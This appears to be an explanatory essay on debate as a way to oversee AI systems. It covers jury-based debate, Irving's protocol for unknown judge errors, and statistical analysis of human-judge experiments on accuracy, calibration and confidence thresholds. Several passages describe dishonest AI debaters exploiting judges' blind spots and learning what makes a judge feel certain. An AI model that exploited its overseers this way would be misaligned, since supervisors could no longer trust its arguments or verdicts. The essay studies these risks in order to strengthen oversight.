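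Voudouris proposes "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge the debate. If three judges each have a blind spot covering 1 per cent of questions, and their blind spots are unrelated, at least two of them will be wrong on only about 0.03 per cent of questions. This leaves a dishonest debater far fewer questions to exploit. If the judges share a blind spot, the jury is wrong on the full 1 per cent and is as easy to exploit as one judge. Voudouris calls juries only a partial remedy because a vote can amplify a bias that jurors share.

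In a related paper, Voudouris, Witte and Akata refer to this problem as judge hacking and call for further solutions. Carro and colleagues present their panel results as early evidence on several questions from that paper, including whether juries should be diverse, whether jurors should talk to each other and how much their confidence should count. But they assigned the statements their debaters argued for, so the debaters could not search for whatever false claim a jury was most likely to accept. The experiment therefore does not show how well a jury would withstand deliberate exploitation.

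### Irving's protocol for unknown errors

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) changes the rules of debate, rather than adding judges, so that the result does not depend on a few wrong answers from the judge. Irving co-wrote the 2018 proposal and now works at UK AISI.

The protocol assumes that the judge makes few errors but that nobody knows which questions she gets wrong. Let μ be a probability distribution over the questions that a debate might put to the judge. The protocol assumes that her chance of wrongly answering a question drawn from μ is at most ε. If ε is 1 per cent and there are 10,000 equally likely questions, she may be wrong on up to 100 of them.

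In the debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob also chooses a rule that marks some questions, and whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of questions, measured by μ.

An honest Bob can mark exactly the questions the judge gets wrong, since we assume there are few enough of them. Alice therefore cannot win with an argument that depends on the judge's mistakes. A dishonest Bob can use the same power to overturn correct answers, so Alice needs an argument that still holds whichever fraction ε of the answers he overturns. Irving states that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if such an argument exists.

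Suppose the biologist follows the custom in her field and says that cells from one mouse are independent observations. Bob marks that question and changes her answer to no. Alice now has to defend the mouse paper with another argument, perhaps a second analysis that compares the averages of many animals. If the paper contains no other support, Alice loses. She would also lose if the biologist had been right and Bob had overruled her, unless Alice had another argument that he could not also overrule.

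The choice of μ matters a lot. It could describe the questions people normally answer, but trained debaters might put very different questions to the judge. A reviewer who is wrong on only 1 per cent of ordinary questions could be wrong on most of the strange ones a skilled debater comes up with. Alternatively, μ could describe the questions that trained debaters reach. Developers can observe these by running debates, but they still have to assume that the judge is nearly always right about them.

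Bob cannot write out his decision for every possible question in advance, so Irving borrows the saved copy from cross-examination. This copy of Bob from the start of the debate, called Cliff, decides whether to mark each question that reaches the judge, and the debaters reset him after every answer. They also ask him about questions sampled from μ to check that he marks no more than the permitted fraction. But Cliff may need to work out a great deal before the debate begins, and Irving does not know how to avoid this. Irving is also unsure how well the protocol would work with debaters of limited computing power.

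In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could know ε when many of the questions have no answer key. He also doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's power to overrule the judge's answers. In his analogy, the judge answers questions about whether computer programs ever stop, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could overrule the judge's answer to every one of them. The same could happen to a paper on a narrow topic if μ covers all of science.

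Irving's reply dealt only with how to choose ε. If a larger, more expert team with more time gives more accurate answers, researchers could compare the judge's answers with the team's. This also requires knowing μ, which he said is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its tasks, then lower it slightly. He conceded that this method chooses ε for competitiveness rather than safety.

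Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that human error needed a much more detailed theory. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a predictable direction. On this view, ε varies with the conditions under which the judge works. The biologist may have a higher error rate at the end of a long day, after reading a debater who has learned what persuades her, than on a quiet morning.

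Comparing the biologist's answers with an expert team's would also miss any errors they share. Suppose the team rechecks 1,000 of her answers and correctly changes eight, which suggests an error rate ε of 0.8 per cent. If the team shares her misconception about another 20, her true error rate is 2.8 per cent. An honest Bob could not then correct all her errors under a protocol set to tolerate 1 per cent.

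## What the gains in accuracy and confidence imply

Carro and colleagues report that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before a debate to 57.6 per cent after it. For an editor deciding whether to give her referees a debate, the size of this benefit depends on whether she compares 57.6 per cent with the same judges' accuracy before the debate, the accuracy of judges who talked to a consultant instead, or the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

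### Three comparisons in one experiment

The percentages are based on small samples. Of the 92 judges who read a debate, 38 chose the right statement beforehand and 53 afterwards. Of the 80 who talked to a consultant, 41 were right beforehand and 39 afterwards. The intervals below are calculated from these counts using the usual approximate formulas, with no correction for the number of comparisons.

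| Comparison | Counts | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the debate against before it | 53 and 38 of 92 | +16.3 | +6.6 to +26.0 |
| Debate against consultancy | 53 of 92 and 39 of 80 | +8.9 | −6.0 to +23.8 |
| Debate against chance | 53 of 92 and one half | +7.6 | −2.5 to +17.7 |

The before-and-after comparison is the most precise because it compares each judge's answer with their own earlier one. Carro's team used McNemar's test, which leaves out the 69 judges who gave the same answer twice and uses only the 23 who changed. Nineteen of those 23 switched to the right answer. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3 per cent of the time. The published p-value is higher, at .028, because the researchers adjusted it for the many tests they ran.

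Aimless changes of mind could account for roughly a quarter of the improvement, because more judges started out wrong (54) than right (38). If a quarter of each group had switched for no good reason, about four more judges would have been right at the end, compared with the actual gain of 15. But judges who started out wrong switched much more often (35 per cent) than those who started out right (11 per cent), a difference that chance would seldom produce (p ≈ .007). Asking another group the same question twice, with no debate in between, would give a better estimate of the effect of aimless switching.

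Debate's nine-point lead over consultancy is not significant by itself (p ≈ .24). With groups of this size, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true lead of about 21 points. Detecting a nine-point lead that reliably would take about 500 judges in each group. Carro and colleagues had calculated that 20 judges for each combination of procedure and prior belief would be enough to detect a medium-sized interaction between the two, rather than a lead for one procedure.

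Final scores may understate debate's advantage, because the debate group started ten points lower. Comparing how often judges switched answers avoids this problem. Judges who were right at the start kept their answer in 34 of 38 cases with debate and in 23 of 41 with consultancy. Judges who were wrong at the start corrected themselves in 19 of 54 cases with debate and in 16 of 39 with consultancy. If both groups had started at 50 per cent and switched at these rates, they would have finished at about 62.3 and 48.6 per cent. That lead of about 14 points is barely significant (p ≈ .045) before any correction for multiple tests.

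On these figures, debate beat consultancy only because fewer judges gave up a right answer. Rahman and colleagues found much the same in their experiment on COVID-19 claims. Their mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6 per cent of debates and 22.9 per cent of consultancies. When they grouped all judges by initial confidence, those in debates abandoned fewer right answers at every level. Judges who began with low confidence, for example, abandoned 11.8 per cent of their right answers in debates and 40.7 per cent in consultancies. The rate at which judges corrected wrong answers did not differ significantly between debates and consultancies at any level. An opponent seems to help mainly by protecting judges from a misleading adviser.

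The larger COVID-19 experiment is also better evidence that debate beats consultancy at all. Debate led by ten points overall, with an interval of about 4 to 16 points if all 896 verdicts were independent. They were not quite independent, because each person judged several claims, an average of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies, and one person's verdicts may be correlated. If that correlation were 0.1, the 448 debates would count as about 252 independent verdicts and the 448 consultancies as about 287. The interval would widen to about 2 to 18 points, which still excludes zero.

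The comparison with chance is the least favourable to debate. These 92 judges were 57.6 per cent accurate, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 47 to 68 per cent, so they may have done no better than chance. Adding the people who read a debate before a discussion gives 190 correct verdicts out of 324, or 58.6 per cent, with an interval of 53 to 64 per cent. Lay judges who read these debates therefore probably do slightly better than chance.

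The same imprecision affects the claim that judges could apply what they learned to a related question. Judges who answered a new question after the debate scored 58.4 per cent, almost the same as those who answered the original one, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But their interval for the difference includes scores up to 13 points lower on the new question, and a drop that large would remove most of a 16-point gain.

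### Why the judges started below 50 per cent

The judges' starting accuracy of 41.3 per cent was worse than guessing. The experiment's design made a low start likely, because about half of the judges held a false general belief that favoured the false statement. The recruits were already fairly balanced between the two beliefs, and where they were not, a program randomly removed people from the larger group. Carro and colleagues also matched each false statement to the true one in detail and approximate length.

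The researchers wanted judges with a true belief and judges with a false one so that they could count how often a debate corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. The false belief drew judges towards the wrong answer. Before the debate, only 9 of the 45 judges who held it chose the right answer, compared with 29 of the 47 who held the true belief. Chance also lowered this group's initial accuracy, since the other four groups in the study began at between 50 and 52 per cent.

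Because the judges started low, 8.7 of the 16.3 points they gained only brought them up to the level of a coin toss. Judges with the false belief rose from 20 to 44 per cent, so their entire gain was below that level. A debate that merely made them unsure would have raised their accuracy. Becoming unsure is still useful to a supervisor, because an unsure person may ask for help, but it is different from knowing the answer.

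The size of the gain also depends on how many judges hold the true belief. If nine in ten held it, and judges with true and false beliefs behaved as they did in the experiment, accuracy would rise from 57.5 to 67.6 per cent, a gain of ten points instead of sixteen. These figures are rough because neither group improved significantly when considered separately. For a panel of specialists, the equivalent proportion is the share of questions on which their field's common assumptions are correct. The biologist might gain little from a debate about animal handling but a lot from one about whether to count cells or mice.

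### What a verdict is worth when few claims are false

In most of these experiments, judges choose between two answers, one of which is false. But a reviewer or supervisor usually faces a single claim, and most of the claims they check may be true. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are false and that a judge is equally accurate on true and false ones. The table compares the accuracy of the 92 lay judges with the 84 per cent that Michael and colleagues found when people debated questions about hidden stories.

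| | Accuracy of 57.6% | Accuracy of 84% |
|---|---|---|
| False claims the judge rejects | 58 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| True claims the judge rejects | 382 of 900 | 144 of 900 |
| Chance that a rejection is right | 13% | 37% |
| Chance that an acceptance is wrong | 8% | 2% |

Even the more accurate judge is wrong in most of her rejections, because there are nine times as many true claims for her to reject by mistake. If a share f of claims is false and the judge's accuracy is a, the chance that a rejection is right is

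fa / (fa + (1 − f)(1 − a))

If a judge is equally accurate on true and false claims, most of her rejections will be right only when her accuracy is higher than the share of claims that are true. With one false claim in ten, she therefore needs more than 90 per cent accuracy. Someone who accepted every claim without reading it would be right 90 per cent of the time but would never catch a false one.

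The more accurate judge can still be very useful if a rejection leads to a further check rather than a final decision. She would send 228 of the 1,000 claims to a statistician, including 84 of the 100 false ones. A random selection of 228 claims would include about 23 false ones. The less accurate judge would send 440 claims and catch 58 false ones, compared with about 44 in a random selection of that size. Debates as effective as those about the stories would therefore make a good filter, but the effect that Carro's team measured would save a statistician very little work.

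An editor can also change the base rate by choosing which claims to debate. If she debates only claims that a critic has already questioned, and 40 per cent of those are false, a judge with 84 per cent accuracy will be right in 78 per cent of rejections, and a judge with 57.6 per cent accuracy will be right in 48 per cent. But the questioned claims are likely to be harder, so the judge may be less accurate on them.

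The arithmetic also simplifies by assuming that referees are equally accurate on true and false claims. A referee who knows that most published analyses are acceptable will lean towards accepting, and so will wrongly reject fewer true claims but let more false ones through. To apply the arithmetic to a real group of referees, an editor would have to measure the two error rates separately, on a set of papers with a realistic proportion of flawed ones.

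### Three ways to measure confidence

The arithmetic so far treats all verdicts alike. If a judge knew which of her verdicts were doubtful, she could send only those for a further check, even if her overall accuracy were modest.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that are correct. A perfectly calibrated judge is right 70 per cent of the time when she says 70 per cent. The usual measure of departures from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the verdicts into bands of similar confidence and calculate

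ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

where N is the total number of verdicts, n_b is the number in band b, a_b is the share of those that are correct, and c_b is their average confidence. A lower value is better.

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. It is

(1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

where p_i is the stated probability that verdict i is correct, and y_i is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Lower is better again. A judge who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

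Selective accuracy is accuracy among only those verdicts whose confidence reaches a chosen threshold. To interpret it, one also needs the coverage, which is the share of all verdicts that reach the threshold:

selective accuracy = correct verdicts at or above the threshold / all verdicts at or above the threshold

Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts. She is 90 per cent confident in five of them and gets four right, and 60 per cent confident in the other five and gets three right. The table compares her with two judges who give the same ten verdicts but state their confidence differently.

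| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Selective accuracy at a threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five verdicts, 60% for five | 0.05 | 0.205 | 80%, with half of the verdicts kept |
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.210 | No verdict reaches the threshold |
| 99% for five verdicts, 60% for five | 0.095 | 0.218 | 80%, with half of the verdicts kept |

The second judge is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help a supervisor decide which verdicts to check. The third judge's confidence is exaggerated, but it is as useful for this as the first judge's. To sort verdicts, a supervisor needs confidence that is higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. The supervisor can correct for exaggeration by testing the judge on claims with known answers.

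### Confidence after a debate

Michael and colleagues measured calibration in their story debates, using bands ten percentage points wide. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the final verdicts was 0.11 after debates between people and 0.17 after consultancies with a human consultant. When GPT-4 argued, the ECE was 0.16 for debate and 0.17 for consultancy, so the improvement appeared only with the more skilled human debaters.

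In all four conditions, judges were overconfident when they stated a confidence of 90 per cent or more. After debates between people, verdicts given with at least 95 per cent confidence were right 88 per cent of the time, only four points above the average for all verdicts. Below 90 per cent, judges of these debates tended to be underconfident, while judges who had talked to a human consultant were overconfident.

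The logarithmic scoring rule used for these judges heavily penalises near certainty in a wrong answer. In the consultancies and in the debates with GPT-4, the judges were right in 74 to 80 per cent of sessions, but their average score was between −1.16 and −1.24. They would have scored higher, at −1, by stopping at once with 50 per cent on each answer. Some of the loss came from the penalty for extra rounds.

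These judges also had unusual help with calibration. Their screen showed the score they would receive if each answer were correct, they learned the right answer after every debate, and they competed on a leaderboard. Referees seldom find out whether they were right, so they have much less opportunity to learn how often the judgements they make with 90 per cent confidence are correct.

A judge's identity may be as informative as her confidence. The two best judges heard 36 debates between people and were right every time, and everyone in the better half of the group was right at least 90 per cent of the time. Picking out the best performers afterwards exaggerates their skill, since some were lucky. Still, an editor who keeps records could give more weight to a referee's past accuracy than to how sure he sounds.

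Rahman and colleagues report Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.231 for their COVID-19 judges after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A constant rating of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, so the judges' confidence ratings were worse than that after consultancies and better after debates. But even after debates, when judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time, their ratings were less accurate as probabilities than a constant 70 per cent, which would have scored about 0.21. Both groups were most overconfident when they claimed more than 80 per cent confidence.

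The rating scale may be part of the problem. A judge who picks one of two answers and rates her confidence at 30 out of 100 probably means that she is unsure, but the Brier score treats this as a 70 per cent chance that her answer is wrong.

Debate and consultancy also changed confidence in different ways. Among mainstream judges who started and finished with a wrong answer, confidence rose by 20.0 points after a consultancy and 9.9 after a debate. Among sceptics who kept a right answer, it rose by 10.4 points after a consultancy and 16.7 after a debate. Rahman and colleagues also calculated an overall measure, weighting confidence by correctness so that a rise means judges moved towards the truth. This measure rose by about 15 points in both groups after debates. After consultancies, it rose by 6.9 points among sceptics and fell by 12.6 among mainstream judges. Because the measure reflects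 changes in both verdict and confidence, it does not show how much calibration improved.

In the experiment on scientific topics, both procedures made judges more confident.

| Judges | Accuracy, before → after | Average confidence (0–100), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 |
| Debate, true general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 55.3 → 66.2 |
| Debate, false general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 61.2 → 69.6 |
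| Consultancy, all | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57.4 → 73.4 |

Consultancy increased confidence by 16 points while accuracy fell slightly. After a debate, confidence rose less than accuracy did, so the two moved closer together. Discussion among judges had an effect more like consultancy's. In the groups that talked after reading a debate, average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 while accuracy stayed about the same. A reviewer who feels more confident after talking to an adviser or a colleague may therefore be no more accurate.

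The two middle rows matter most to anyone who plans to rely on confidence. After the debate, judges with the false general belief were slightly more confident than those with the true one, although they were right 44 per cent of the time and the others 70 per cent. A specialist's confidence can be misleading in the same way when her field shares a misconception. If the biologist has always seen people count cells as independent observations, she may be very sure of a wrong verdict.

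Confidence before the debate is also a poor guide to who will be right afterwards. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who began with low confidence were right 76.7 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 66.7 per cent for those with moderate confidence and 70.7 per cent for those with strong confidence. The 76.7 per cent figure probably comes from only 30 debates. Carro's team found that less confident judges gained about four points more, but the difference was not significant. An editor should not assume that a referee who starts out unsure will give a less reliable verdict after a debate.

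### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Carro and colleagues tested directly whether confidence could separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones. They combined the judges from the simplest debate experiment with those who later took part in a discussion, and used the answers and confidence ratings that all the judges gave immediately after the debate. Overall accuracy was 61.3 per cent. It was 74.0 per cent among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0 per cent among those with at least 85. Of all the verdicts, 27.6 per cent met the higher threshold.

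These percentages fit a total of 217 verdicts, of which 60 reached the confidence threshold of 85 and 45 of those were right. On that reading, the other 157 verdicts were right 56 per cent of the time. The difference of 19 points is larger than chance would normally produce (p ≈ .006), so confidence did help to predict whether a verdict was right. But the interval for the accuracy of those 60 verdicts runs from about 63 to 84 per cent, and raising the threshold from 75 to 85 improved accuracy by only one point and still left a quarter of the selected verdicts wrong.

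How much this helps depends on what happens to the other verdicts. If C is the coverage, A the selective accuracy and c the accuracy of the further check, the whole procedure is right with probability

CA + (1 − C)c

If C = 0.276, A = 0.75 and the check is perfect (c = 1), a supervisor who uses confidence to choose which verdicts to check ends up with the right answer 93 per cent of the time. Checking the same number of verdicts at random would give 89 per cent. In this experiment, the supervisor would have had to check nearly three-quarters of the verdicts, for a gain of about four percentage points over random checking.

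Judges' confidence can also fail to indicate accuracy at all. In the experiment on rhetoric by Liu and colleagues, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

Model judges are no more consistent. When Carro's team instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the true general belief, it was right 93 per cent of the time after a debate, with an average confidence of 82. When they gave it the false belief, it was right 8 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 80. A confidence threshold could do little to separate these groups. This is an extreme case, because the model had been instructed to hold a mistaken view.

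*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) is more encouraging. It describes JEV, an inexpensive model judge whose confident verdicts are accepted and whose uncertain ones are passed on for a further check. JEV's confidence is the probability it assigns to its most likely label. Accuracy generally rose with confidence, though unevenly. On HaluEval, a test of how well models detect invented facts, JEV made 171 apparent errors in 2,491 verdicts with a confidence of at least 90 per cent (about 7 per cent). GPT-6, a much larger model, made 296 in 2,883 (about 10 per cent).

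Many of the apparent errors were mistakes in the answer key. After people rechecked 240 of the answers, only 10 of JEV's 30 apparent errors and 4 of GPT-6's 32 remained. These counts include verdicts at every level of confidence, so they do not give a corrected error rate for the confident ones. But they show that anyone who tests a confidence threshold needs to recheck the answers that a confident judge got "wrong", especially when the judge is a specialist, who may know more than the people who wrote the questions.

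### When confidence can decide which claims need a further check

Whether a confident verdict can stand without a further check depends partly on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that a check costs k, that it always finds the right answer, and that leaving a wrong verdict in place costs L. Skipping the check saves money on average when

(1 − A)L < k

At the 75 per cent selective accuracy in the experiment on scientific topics, a supervisor should skip the check only if the harm from a mistake would be less than four times the burden of checking. At the 88 per cent accuracy of the most confident judges in the story debates, the limit is about eight times. Publishing a false result about a drug is far worse than using an hour of a statistician's time, so neither figure would justify skipping the check there.

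When most claims are true, a confident rejection can be much more likely to be wrong than a confident acceptance. If one claim in ten is false and confident verdicts are 75 per cent accurate on true and false claims alike, about 3.6 per cent of confident acceptances and 75 per cent of confident rejections are wrong. At 88 per cent accuracy, the figures are about 1.5 and 55 per cent. A supervisor who sees mostly sound claims should therefore check almost every rejection, however sure the judge is, and can use confidence to decide which acceptances to check. With a 3.6 per cent error rate, she would skip the check on a confident acceptance if accepting a false claim were less bad than having to do about 28 checks.

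These error rates have to come from a test on similar claims, with the same judges and debaters of similar skill. The test also needs a fair number of confident verdicts. A judge whose true error rate above the threshold was 5 per cent would get 59 confident verdicts in a row right slightly less than 5 per cent of the time, so an unbroken run of 59 is reasonable evidence that her error rate is below 5 per cent, but a run of ten is not. The calibration results for people come from students, researchers and members of the public, so they don't give a reliable threshold for referees judging work in their own field.

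Michael and colleagues hope that when an argument becomes too complex to follow, judges will at least report that they are unsure. Confidence is a good guide to further checks in that situation, because the biologist usually knows when she has lost track of an argument about correlations between cells. But she will not ask for help when she mistakes a false belief for knowledge, or when a debater has learned what makes her feel certain.

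Random checks of confident verdicts can reveal such errors. If 4 per cent of the confident acceptances are wrong, checking 50 of them at random has about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. The checker must not share the judge's misconception, so for papers like the one about the mice, the editor should send the sample to a statistician rather than another biologist.
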